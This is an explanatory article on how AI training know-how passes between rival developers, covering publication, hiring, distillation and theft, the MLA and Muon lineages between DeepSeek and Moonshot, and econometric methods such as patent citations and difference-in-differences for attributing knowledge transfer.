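# Tracing how AI training know-how passes between rival developers

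## What is AI training know-how, and how does it reach a rival?

AI training know-how is what a developer knows about training an AI model well, whether or not anyone has written it down. It includes the model's design, the mixture of data, the settings of a training run, the code, and the many things the developer tried that failed. Rival developers constantly learn from one another by reading each other's papers, downloading each other's released models and hiring each other's staff. Competitors and governments say that some also steal. It is hard to prove that a particular advance came from a rival, because the developer that benefited holds most of the evidence and the one that complains usually has a financial or policy interest in the answer.

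### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a neural network, a program that turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection between layers. Together they make up the finished model, so anyone with the weights file and suitable computers can run it. Training sets the weights with an algorithm that measures how far the model's output is from a target, calculates which way to move each weight to shrink the error, moves them all a little, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey written by more than 100 experts, explains that most leading models use the transformer architecture, whose "attention" mechanism helps the model focus on the relevant parts of its input.

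Pretraining has traditionally been the largest stage. The model processes a vast body of text and learns to predict what comes next, which gives it a great deal of knowledge but leaves it awkward to use. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models larger.

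Know-how is one of three inputs to AI training, along with computing power and data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research institute RAND, calls it "algorithmic insights" and excludes chips, raw datasets and finished weights from the definition. A new way of cleaning data, for example, counts as an insight. The report also cites an estimate that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, such insights halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, what a given chip can achieve grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or nearly three, each year.

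Most of the cost of training know-how comes from searching for methods that work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, estimated that the computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million. It said this figure excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. Analysts cited in the RAND report estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A rival that received the finished recipe could skip much of the search.

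### Written and tacit knowledge

Code, papers and settings files hold the written part of know-how. The rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people have not written down and pass on mainly by working together. The usual reference is *The TEA Set* (1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins traced how physicists in different laboratories learned to build a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, after two years of military secrecy. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

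The laser was small and cheap, and much was soon published about it. Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had got it to work. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Of the twelve links through which the technique spread, four involved a person moving for a longer stay. In two cases, respondents described failing to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

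Some of this was concealment. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the builders also did not know what made their own machines work. One laboratory's laser depended on a property of an electrical component that everyone thought insignificant, and only an experienced visitor noticed. Another laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the fine tolerances its source had led it to expect. Yet a competitor got by with electrodes filed by hand, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

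Collins's findings may carry over to AI only in part. He chose his case because it suited the argument, and he wrote that the field was probably untypical in that respect because it was new and experimental. Software can also be copied perfectly, while lasers cannot. One British group built what it thought was an exact replica of a laser, and it never worked. A larger share of AI know-how can therefore be passed on as files, but judgement is harder to transfer, such as knowing which of fifty settings to change when a run goes wrong. Collins could also tell when a transfer had succeeded, because his laser either fired or did not. Nobody tracing AI know-how has such a clear test, because a language model improves by degrees and for many reasons at once.

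The law also separates the two kinds of knowledge, though only roughly. It protects trade secrets, meaning valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, against improper taking or use. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article critical of the race to loosen AI rules, points out that this protection does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. An engineer may lawfully take her skill to a competitor but not the files, and a secret recipe can still count as a trade secret even if she has memorised it.

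### The routes between developers

Publication is the most open route. Google researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and nearly every competitor now builds on it. Developers also release code and weights, which others can download and train further. In January 2025, DeepSeek made several smaller models from weights that Alibaba and Meta had released. Lineage is this descent of one model's weights from another's.

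Hiring transfers tacit know-how as well. In 2025, for example, Meta recruited a group of OpenAI researchers for a new laboratory. Earlier research cited in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) gives direct evidence that firms outside AI gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from knowledge-rich employers.

Know-how can reach a rival without the owner's consent, through leaks or theft. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that American prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. No court has ruled on the charge.

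In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anyone who can buy access to the teacher can collect its outputs, so a rival can do this without hiring the other developer's staff or obtaining its files. In 2026, Anthropic alleged that Chinese developers had distilled its Claude models.

Several developers may buy training examples and human grading from the same vendor, so one breach can expose them all. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, a data company, after attackers breached it through a poisoned version of a widely used open-source library, and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened their own investigations. The article describes what the breach may have exposed but does not establish that any competitor received it.

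Independent discovery, in which two developers reach the same method without either learning it from the other, is an alternative explanation to every one of these routes. Collins thought it possible even for the laser he studied, and noted that one British and one French laboratory had built the more advanced version within six months of the Canadians. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the time until somebody else finds the same thing as part of an insight's "shelf life", which they put at weeks for some innovations and years for others. Two developers can also look connected because of a confounder, a common cause such as a public paper that both read in the same month, even though neither influenced the other.

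### Why insights are harder to contain than weights

A model's weights are one very large file, so a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops, as RAND's earlier work on protecting weights recommends. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that insights, by contrast, are spread across developers' hard drives, documents, chat messages, and the memories of researchers and executives, and many engineers need them daily to do their work.

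Participants in RAND's workshop said that the transformer's attention mechanism, one of the most valuable ideas in the field, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The report finds no strong relation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. A competitor can also infer part of a model's design from its answers, speed or published test results.

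The report lists 44 ways to obtain insights. Six apply specifically to insights, including using former employees' knowledge, drawing people out in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Twenty specialists rated the methods, either at a workshop in May 2025 or separately. They judged several feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, mostly because those methods exploit carelessness. The ratings are judgements of what could happen, and the report does not count how often it does. It also does not try to measure what the theft of any particular insight would be worth.

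Stolen weights can be used at once, while a stolen method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. That recipient, however, can apply it to every later model. RAND's main remedy is to divide know-how into compartments so that few people hold all of it. This would also help an investigator, because the list of people cleared for a compartment shows who had access. It does little against a remark over dinner, which leaves no record.

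### Access, transfer, use and gain

A full attribution has to show four things. Access means that the rival could reach the material. Transfer means that the rival received it, and use that the rival trained with it, or made training decisions by it. Gain means that the rival got a better model as a result:

gain = performance with the material − performance without it

The last term is the counterfactual, what the receiving developer would have achieved without the transferred material. Nobody observes it directly.

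Access, transfer, use and gain form a chain in which each step requires the one before it, so doubt accumulates. If an investigator is 95% sure of access, 80% sure of transfer given access, 50% sure of use given transfer, and 50% sure of gain given use, the probability of all four is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 19%.

An invented case shows how such doubts arise. Before she resigns, an engineer at a developer called Alder copies a file of settings for its reinforcement learning runs and a log of runs that failed. She joins a rival, Birch. Nine months later, Birch releases a model that solves 70% of a set of programming problems, up from 55% for its previous model.

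| Record | Who holds it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the engineer's downloads | Alder | Access, once she works at Birch |
| News that Birch hired her | Public | Access; perhaps transfer of her skill, though not of the files |
| One of Alder's files on a Birch server | Birch | Transfer |
| Alder's unusual settings in the code that trained the new model | Birch | Use, unless Birch's earlier experiments had led to the same settings |
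| Birch's scores of 55% and 70% | Public | None of the four alone: more chips or better data could explain the rise |
| Two training runs, alike except for Alder's settings | Birch, if anyone did them | Gain, at the scale of those runs |

Alder and the newspapers can see the downloads, the hire and the higher score. Together these make a persuasive story, but they establish only access to the files. Birch holds all the evidence about whether the files were transferred and used. The log of failed runs is even harder to trace, because Birch would use it to avoid repeating Alder's mistakes. That would save months but leave no mark on the model.

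If investigators suspect distillation or copied weights, they can also examine the models using a provenance test, which is a statistical test of whether a model or text derives from a given source model. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the test's false positive rate, meaning how often it gives a positive result when there is no derivation.

Real cases reach different stages of transfer. PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found no sign that the engineer improperly took weights or source code, and that investigators have not established whether the device captured anything useful or who, if anyone, received it. PJ Media is a partisan outlet, and its account relies on the prosecutors' complaint and on OpenAI. If the charge is true, the case shows an attempt to gain access, but transfer remains unproven. The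 invented engineer's case is closer to a dispute over a product, in which OpenAI alleges that a former employee took confidential files to Apple (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). Apple had already made nearly identical allegations of its own.

### Who needs to know

Courts need tracing to decide whether somebody took or used a trade secret, and gain matters to them mostly when setting damages. A developer that suspects a leak cares first about transfer, because it wants to close the channel. Export-control officials try to keep advanced AI out of certain countries, largely by restricting chips, and they want to know how much a rival's progress owes to foreign know-how that got through anyway. Sytsma (2026), in another RAND report, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that such controls can delay the technology's spread but may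 not contain it permanently, and the delay would be shorter if know-how travels freely. Forecasters want to predict how fast followers will catch up with leaders, so they can tolerate uncertainty about any single case if they have a fair estimate of the average gain.

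## What do papers, code and released model files show about who learned from whom?

Outsiders cannot watch a developer's training run, but developers often publish papers, code or model files that can show they trained with somebody else's technique. This method of tracing works well only for companies that publish in detail.

### How strong each kind of document is

The best evidence is a developer's own statement that it adopted a named technique from a named source. The developer knows what it did and seldom gains by falsely crediting a competitor, though its statement may be vague about how much it took.

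A released configuration file can show that two models share a design, but not where the design came from. Developers who release weights include this short file, which lists the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers. Software uses it to rebuild the model before loading the weights, and a wrong entry would usually stop the model from running, so the file is a reliable record of the design. A match is stronger evidence that one team learned from the other when the shared values are unusual. Many teams would independently choose 64 of some component because powers of two suit the hardware, but few would choose 61.

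A citation shows that the authors knew of a work when they wrote. This is evidence of access but only weak evidence that they used the work, because people also cite out of courtesy or to survey a field. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) cites ten papers in one sentence about newer training algorithms but builds on only one of them.

Mere similarity is weakest of all, because a confounder such as a shared hardware limit can produce it.

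Papers, code and released model files need dates to show who learned from whom, because a technique has to reach a developer before the training run that used it. Papers usually appear some time after the work they describe. Code repositories are more precise because they log the date of each change.

### DeepSeek's attention method in Moonshot's models

Multi-head latent attention, or MLA, saves memory when a model is answering. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a "key", which is used to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a cache, which becomes very large in a long conversation.

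Earlier remedies stored fewer keys and values, which lowered quality somewhat. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that MLA instead stores one short compressed vector for each token, plus a small key that carries its position, and the model reconstructs the rest. In a layer with 128 heads whose keys and values have 128 numbers each, the ordinary cache holds 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token. With a compressed vector of 512 numbers and a position key of 64, the MLA cache holds 576. DeepSeek reported that performance stayed comparable to ordinary attention, while *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) calls it better.

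DeepSeek introduced MLA with its V2 model in May 2024 and used it again in V3 that December. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, then built on the design. In July 2025 Moonshot published *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report which states that K2's architecture is similar to DeepSeek-V3's and uses MLA. The company's announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, adds that K2 scaled up an earlier model, Moonlight, which also resembled V3. Both DeepSeek-V3 and K2 are mixture-of-experts models, meaning that each layer holds many small sub-networks, or experts, and activates only a few for each token. Moonshot printed the comparison itself:

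| Feature | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Experts active for each token | 8 | 8 |
| Experts in total | 256 | 384 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 |
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |

Here an explicit statement and a match in an odd number, 61, are together enough to establish use. Anyone can check the design because Moonshot released K2's weights.

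Moonshot tested the design before changing the values in the rows that differ. In its experiments, doubling the number of heads lowered the model's prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, while going from 64 to 128 heads raised the computation needed to handle a 128,000-token text by 83%. Activating 8 experts out of 384 reached the same error as DeepSeek's 8 out of 256 with about 13% less training computation. These figures measure the gain from Moonshot's own changes, not from MLA.

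Moonshot was still borrowing from DeepSeek in 2026. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July, uses a version of DeepSeek's MLA in 24 of its 93 layers and Moonshot's own method, Kimi Delta Attention, in the other 69. K3.1 Pro, which followed in November, kept those 69 layers but replaced the MLA in the other 24 with a version of DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

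### Muon, from a speed contest to trillion-weight models

An optimizer is the algorithm that sets how far each weight moves at each training step. The usual choice, AdamW, calculates the step for each weight separately, using that weight's recent corrections. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix, a grid of numbers. A few directions often dominate the correction to this matrix, and Muon evens out the correction across directions so that the model learns along many of them at once.

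It does this by applying a formula several times to the strength *x* of each direction:

f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A direction of strength 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one pass and 0.99 after two, and later passes keep it between about 0.7 and 1.1. Many other sets of three coefficients would do a similar job, so finding these same three in different developers' code is useful evidence of a shared source.

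The Muon optimizer came from the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Keller Jordan and colleagues described it in a 2024 blog post and published the code. A search limited to journals and conference papers would miss its origin.

In February 2025 Liu and colleagues, nearly all of them at Moonshot, reported using Muon to train Moonlight. They credited Jordan's group and kept its three coefficients. They also kept its momentum setting of 0.95, which controls how much past corrections count, after testing other values and finding no consistent gain. Since they credited the group, the matching numbers only confirm where the method came from. If a paper gave no credit, the same three coefficients would be strong evidence that the developer had seen Jordan's code or something derived from it.

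Moonshot had to change Muon before it worked at scale. The team found that Muon's advantage shrank as models grew and trained on more text, partly because some weights kept growing. They added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The typical size of a raw Muon update is 1/√m, where m is the longer side of the matrix, so large matrices change too slowly and small ones too fast. To correct this, Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2√m. For a matrix whose longer side is 7,168, this raises the typical size from 0.012 to 0.2, at the lower end of the range the team had observed for AdamW.

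Liu and colleagues acknowledge that others were working on the same fixes. Weight decay had recently appeared in Muon's public code, and two other groups had discussed the scaling problem at about the same time. So even with documentation this good, the borrowed idea is easier to date and credit than the improvements to it.

Moonshot estimated that the repaired Muon needed about 52% of the training computation AdamW needed for comparable performance. This is closer to a measured gain than anything in the evidence on MLA. But Moonshot ran the test itself, and the saving comes from both Jordan's idea and Moonshot's repairs.

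Moonshot added another safeguard for K2, which it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. In a trial with a smaller model, the scores that attention uses to compare tokens had risen above 1,000, high enough to destabilise training. The new step, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce those scores whenever the largest score passes 100. Moonshot could not use one existing remedy because K2 uses DeepSeek's attention method, MLA, which never writes out its keys in full when the model is answering. DeepSeek's method therefore influenced Moonshot's optimizer, MuonClip.

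Other developers also used the result. *Motif 3* (August 2026), a paper on another large model, states that its team trained with Muon and followed MuonClip. Its version of QK-Clip for MLA rescales the same parts as Moonshot's and leaves the same part alone, a detailed match that a general similarity between optimizers would not produce. *MeqMuon* (2026), a paper on a variant of Muon, reports that DeepSeek-V4 also used Muon, with a scaling coefficient of 0.18 where Moonshot had used 0.2. This second-hand account suggests that know-how passed in both directions between Moonshot and DeepSeek, though the coefficient alone cannot show whether DeepSeek learned the scaling step from Moonshot's paper or worked it out from Jordan's code.

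A developer that copies a published technique exactly may also benefit less from it than the previous user did. *Dion3* (2026), which proposes a related optimizer that needs less computation than Muon, attributes Moonshot's success with Muon partly to luck and fit. Older versions of two standard software packages happened to split the optimizer's data in a way that suited Muon, and Moonshot's mixture-of-experts design kept most matrices small.

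### How models like GPT-3 spread

The two trails follow single techniques, but Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, followed whole models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and eight similar systems. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. By Cottier's dates, Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within 7 months, while the first successful explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier counted a model as a replication if it was trained from scratch with the same architecture and scored within 2% of the original, a standard OPT-175B only just met.

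Most of the developers he studied did what he called incremental research rather than replication. They made a small change to an existing method and got a comparable or better model. K2 fits the same description.

Details of training, architecture and settings were public in all his cases. He estimated that knowing every setting would save 8% of the computing cost of replicating a GPT-3-like model, with a 90% confidence range of 1% to 20%. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, took its settings from GPT-3's paper and saved about a month. He thought the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks.

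Google and DeepMind faced a different bottleneck. Cottier concluded that both already had the engineers, data and computing power, and lacked only the knowledge that models like GPT-3 were so useful and that enlarging them would improve them so predictably. They learned this from GPT-3's success. Such influence is as hard to trace as Alder's log of failed runs, since it leaves no copied coefficient or matching layer count. Cottier did not think independent discovery had played a large part. He estimated that without the papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to reach the same results, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

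These are one researcher's estimates, based on a small set of cases and advice from about 30 experts. Cottier warned that many of his figures could be off by an order of magnitude. He also left out leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have mattered up to then. A similar study today would have to consider them, along with distillation.

Access to weights has changed most. In November 2022 Cottier was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately. Moonshot has since released the weights of K2 and K3. Cottier also gave a 70% chance that the three developers he considered leading, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less about their language models. OpenAI soon did, withholding GPT-4's size, architecture and training method from its March 2023 report and citing competition and safety.

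### What patent citations taught economists

Patents cite earlier patents on related inventions, and economists have long used these citations to trace how knowledge passes from one inventor to another. But the raw counts are misleading. An aircraft patent from Seattle will often cite other Seattle patents because aircraft makers cluster there, whether or not their engineers learn from each other.

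*Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) used control patents to separate local knowledge spillovers from industry clustering. Each patent that cited an earlier one was matched with a patent from about the same time and in the same technology class that did not cite it. If clustering were the whole explanation, the citing patents and the controls would come from the earlier inventor's area equally often. The citing patents did so more often, and the difference was greatest for metropolitan areas. In the newer group of patents, from 1980, citing patents came from the same metropolitan area about two to six times as often as controls, excluding organisations' citations of their own patents. The effect faded with time, as one would expect if knowledge gradually spreads.

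Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean objected in 2005 that the controls were too loose. The 1993 study had matched patents by broad three-digit classes, which can group quite different technologies together. If a control patent came from a technology whose inventors worked in different places, the comparison could show a local effect even if no knowledge had passed. When they matched on much narrower six-digit subclasses, the evidence that citations were concentrated within states and metropolitan areas disappeared, although citations still favoured the inventor's own country. Later researchers have often varied the controls. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, for instance, applies several measures of technological closeness to patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006.

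A citation may also reflect no influence, since patent examiners add many of them and the inventor may never have seen the earlier patent. Jaffe and Trajtenberg, with Michael Fogarty, asked inventors about this in a survey published in 2000. About a quarter of the responses indicated a fairly clear flow of knowledge, another quarter a possible one, and about half none. Even so, the inventors were more likely to have learned from a patent they cited than from a similar one they did not cite. Citations averaged over thousands of patents therefore carry some information about who learned from whom, but a single citation between two firms is weak evidence.

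### Why the method is weaker for AI

The matched design could in principle be applied to AI models. In an invented example, 30 model reports cite DeepSeek's V2 paper, and 12 of those models (40%) use MLA. Of 30 other models of similar size and date whose reports do not cite it, 3 (10%) use MLA. The difference of 30 percentage points looks like influence. But if the controls are also all mixture-of-experts models intended for long documents, their developers have more reason to want a small cache, and 9 of the 30 (30%) use MLA. The difference falls to 10 points, just as the earlier result shrank when Thompson and Fox-Kean used narrower classes.

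There are too few developers of large models for such numbers, and the ones that publish are not a representative sample. The evidence for how MLA and Muon spread comes mostly from companies that released their weights. This method can't show whether OpenAI's flagship models contain MLA, because OpenAI does not publish their design. A map of influence drawn from papers will make open developers look like the main borrowers simply because they describe what they do.

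Citations are less dependable in AI than in patents. American patent applicants have a legal duty to disclose relevant earlier work that they know of, and an examiner checks. AI developers have no such duty when they write technical reports. A developer that learned something from a new employee, or fears a lawsuit, can leave the source out without readers noticing. Developers also cite some papers out of courtesy, which inflates the count. These errors do not cancel out, because courtesy citations go to public papers, while the omitted sources would include know-how that a rival meant to keep private.

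Better citations also wouldn't show how much developers gained from a technique. The matched design counts how many developers adopted it, so adopting an optimizer that halves the cost of training counts the same as adopting a change that saves nothing.

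## Does hiring a rival's researchers carry its know-how across, and how would one tell?

Researchers who change employers take with them tacit knowledge that papers and settings files leave out. Economists have tried for decades to measure how much of this knowledge the new employer uses, mostly by counting how often the firm cites the recruit's patents. They find that a firm draws much more on a recruit's earlier work after hiring her. But nearly half of the increase comes from the recruit building on her own work, and firms tend to hire people whose work already interested them. Public records show which AI researchers changed employers, but seldom what knowledge they brought.

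### Engineers in the chip industry

In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) combined data on patent citations to important semiconductor inventions with the job changes of engineers who held major patents. They found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley. Regions where engineers moved more often between local firms also tended to have more localised citations.

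This may explain why Jaffe and colleagues found that patent citations cluster locally. If engineers change employers without moving house, what they know stays in the area. Silicon Valley was an extreme case. In the 1970s its electronics firms lost more than 35% of their staff in an average year, according to a history of the region quoted in *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010).

But a comparison between regions cannot show whether the moves caused the citations. A region full of fast-growing chip firms would probably have more job changes and more citations between neighbouring firms, even if no engineer passed anything on. For better evidence of causation, researchers need to follow the same firm before and after it hires someone.

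### Before and after, with a control

Economists call the usual method difference-in-differences. It compares how much the firm's use of the recruit's earlier work changed with how much its use of similar work by other people changed:

effect of the hire = (recruit's work, after − before) − (control work, after − before)

Suppose Birch hires an inventor from Alder. Birch cited her patents twice a year before she came and nine times a year afterwards. Over the same years, its citations of a matched set of patents by inventors it did not hire rose from one a year to four. The estimated effect of hiring her is (9 − 2) − (4 − 1) = 4 citations a year.

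Counting only the growth in Birch's citations of her patents would credit the hire with all seven extra citations, although Birch was also citing more of other people's work in the field. Comparing her patents with the control patents only after the move would give 9 − 4 = 5, although Birch already cited her patents more before it hired her. Subtracting the growth in citations of the control patents from the growth in citations of hers gives 7 − 3 = 4. This corrects for both problems, provided that without the hire Birch's citations of her patents would have grown by the same three a year as its citations of the control patents.

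Singh and Agrawal applied this to single-inventor patents filed between 1981 and 1990 in every field of technology. They identified 3,976 whose inventor later moved to another firm. They paired each with a control patent in the same technology class and year, owned by a different firm, whose inventor did not move. Then they counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent in each of the next 12 years. Patents do not record when an inventor changed jobs, so they estimated the date from the inventor's last patent at the old firm and first at the new one, and dropped cases where the gap was longer than four years.

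| Citations by the hiring firm, per patent per year | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Control patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |

The difference between the changes is 0.0246. The numbers are small because they count one firm's citations of one patent in one year. At these rates, a firm would cite a set of 1,000 patents by its recruits about 14 times a year before the move and 40 times a year after it.

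After adjusting for each patent's age and fixed characteristics and for the calendar year, Singh and Agrawal estimated that the citation rate rose by 0.0283. This was 202% of the starting rate, so citations roughly tripled. In the journal version, Singh and Agrawal (2011), the estimate is 219%. Comparing the two groups only after the move, as earlier researchers usually did, would have given an estimate of 484%.

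### Who in the firm uses the recruit's ideas

Firms hire partly in the hope that a recruit's new colleagues will learn from her. To see whether they did, Singh and Agrawal split the increase in citations by who made the new ones. For this analysis they used a more tightly matched sample, in which the total increase was 0.0296.

| Who cited the recruit's earlier patents | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
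| The recruit herself | 46% |
| People who had already been her co-inventors | 22% |
| Everybody else at the firm | 32% |

The recruit accounted for more than a third of the firm's citations of her earlier patents for at least eight years after the move. They had expected her share to shrink quickly as her colleagues picked up what she knew.

If AI researchers behave similarly, much of a rival's know-how stays with the people who brought it. An engineer could rebuild her old employer's training method at her new company and run it well, while few of her colleagues learn to do the same. The company would then lose much of the benefit if she left. Anyone tracing the know-how should therefore look first at the recruit's own projects, because a search for company-wide changes could easily miss it.

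The data limit how far the result carries over. Singh and Agrawal could see only inventors who filed patents both before and after they moved, so they missed recruits who became managers and spent their time teaching others. The share learned by colleagues could be much higher for such recruits. Citations also measure how much an idea is used, not how much is gained from it.

### The selection problem

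Firms look for people in fields they have already decided to enter, and they often take other steps towards the same goal at the same time, such as buying equipment or studying the published work. The hire may therefore be a result of the new direction rather than its cause.

In the example above, suppose Birch recruited the inventor because it had decided to build models that write software. Its citations of general machine-learning patents rose from one a year to four. But if the control patents had specifically covered software-writing models, Birch's citations of them might have risen from one to seven. The estimated effect of the hire would then be (9 − 2) − (7 − 1) = 1 instead of 4.

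Timing gives a partial check. If a firm was already citing an inventor's patents more and more before it hired her, the hire cannot explain the whole rise. In their first sample, Singh and Agrawal found a small rise in the two years before the move. They then matched the patents more closely, also using criteria such as how often the hiring firm had cited each patent before the move and how many patents the inventor already had. The early rise disappeared, and the estimated effect of the hire barely changed.

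That is reassuring, but the economists found tight matches for only 2,543 of the 3,976 recruits' patents, and the ones they had to leave out had drawn more citations before the move. The cleaner estimate therefore omits many of the cases in which the new employer was already most interested in the recruit's work, where the selection problem is worst.

Matching cannot account for a firm that changes direction in the same year it hires. Singh and Agrawal acknowledge this, and they prefer to write that hiring "facilitates" the use of a recruit's ideas rather than causes it. They also warn that their estimate applies to the people firms chose to hire. If firms pick the inventors whose ideas they value most, the next candidate would bring less.

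Better evidence would come from job moves unrelated to the hiring firm's plans. Singh and Agrawal suggest studying inventors who changed jobs because their workplace closed, or because a state changed its law on non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor. An equivalent in AI would be a laboratory that ran out of money and whose staff moved to several rivals, though the rivals would still choose whom to hire.

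### What author lists and career records show about DeepSeek

Anyone studying AI researchers in this way has to start from author lists, career databases and news reports. DeepSeek's author lists are unusually full. Its V3 paper names 197 people and sorts them by role: 148 in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation (labelling examples for training), 17 in business and compliance, and 2 in more than one group. Such a list shows who worked on a model and roughly in what role, but not who proposed a method or where that person learned it. Companies also decide whom to credit. In its first paper, DeepSeek listed 53 contributors from teams such as data annotation and compliance without making them authors.

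Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. OpenAlex links each author to the institutions named on their publications, which gives a rough career history. Their follow-up, the Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), added two more papers and used a stricter rule for including authors.

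| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Affiliated at some time with an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 researchers with American ties in the earlier study, 31 had them for only one year and nine for five years or more. In the update, 13 researchers had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them had returned to China. Researchers with American experience were the most cited group in both studies.

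Zegart and Johnston interpret these careers as a one-way transfer of American knowledge to China, and the update describes the returners as "carrying methods and credentials built inside the U.S. research system". The data document their credentials but don't show which techniques any of them learned in the United States or used at DeepSeek, so the claim about methods is an inference. The American institutions in the 2025 study were mostly universities, whose researchers usually publish their work, so DeepSeek could have learned much of it without hiring anyone. One author had an affiliation with Google, and none had one with OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. On this evidence, American universities helped train some of DeepSeek's staff, but there is little sign that DeepSeek obtained know-how by hiring from the leading American developers.

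### Errors in career databases

Some of the affiliations in the 2025 study look wrong. The American institutions include the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, a cancer hospital and a charity for very young children. They also include ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which publishes copyright licences. It is more likely that the software confused people with the same name, or misread a line of text as an employer, than that DeepSeek's staff had worked at all these places.

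Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested how well OpenAlex tells researchers apart. They took 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe, used language-model agents to work out which papers each had written, and compared the results with OpenAlex's records. OpenAlex's precision, the share of papers listed under a person that he or she really wrote, was "not high" in any region. They found three unrelated sets of institutions under the name Zhiguo Zhang, which probably belonged to three different people. Chinese names are especially easy to confuse because many different names look the same in the Latin alphabet. The benchmark also has weaknesses, since its reference answers came from software too.

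Matching software also confuses institutions. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* gives the example of a company called Optical Sciences being mistaken for the Optical Sciences Center at the University of Arizona. According to the article, such mistakes were once a minor annoyance but can now delay a grant or trigger a review for foreign influence.

These errors push the DeepSeek figures in opposite directions. When the catalogue merges two people with the same name, it can give a researcher who never left China a false American career, so the share trained entirely in China may be higher than 54%. But the catalogue lists only jobs that appear on publications, so an engineer who spent three years training models at OpenAI without publishing would seem never to have worked there. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks*, the 2026 study of moves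 between AI firms, used online professional profiles, which can include such jobs. However, people write their own profiles and may leave out a job or describe it vaguely. The DeepSeek figures also may not hold for other Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Alibaba, whose staff may have followed different paths.

### Moves between leading laboratories

Job changes between the leading American developers matter more directly, because these companies keep their training methods secret. When Meta recruited a group of OpenAI researchers in 2025, news reports could establish who had moved and when. Such reports sometimes also describe a recruit's earlier work, which helps show what they could have known. As with Birch's hire, this is evidence of access and perhaps of some transfer of skill.

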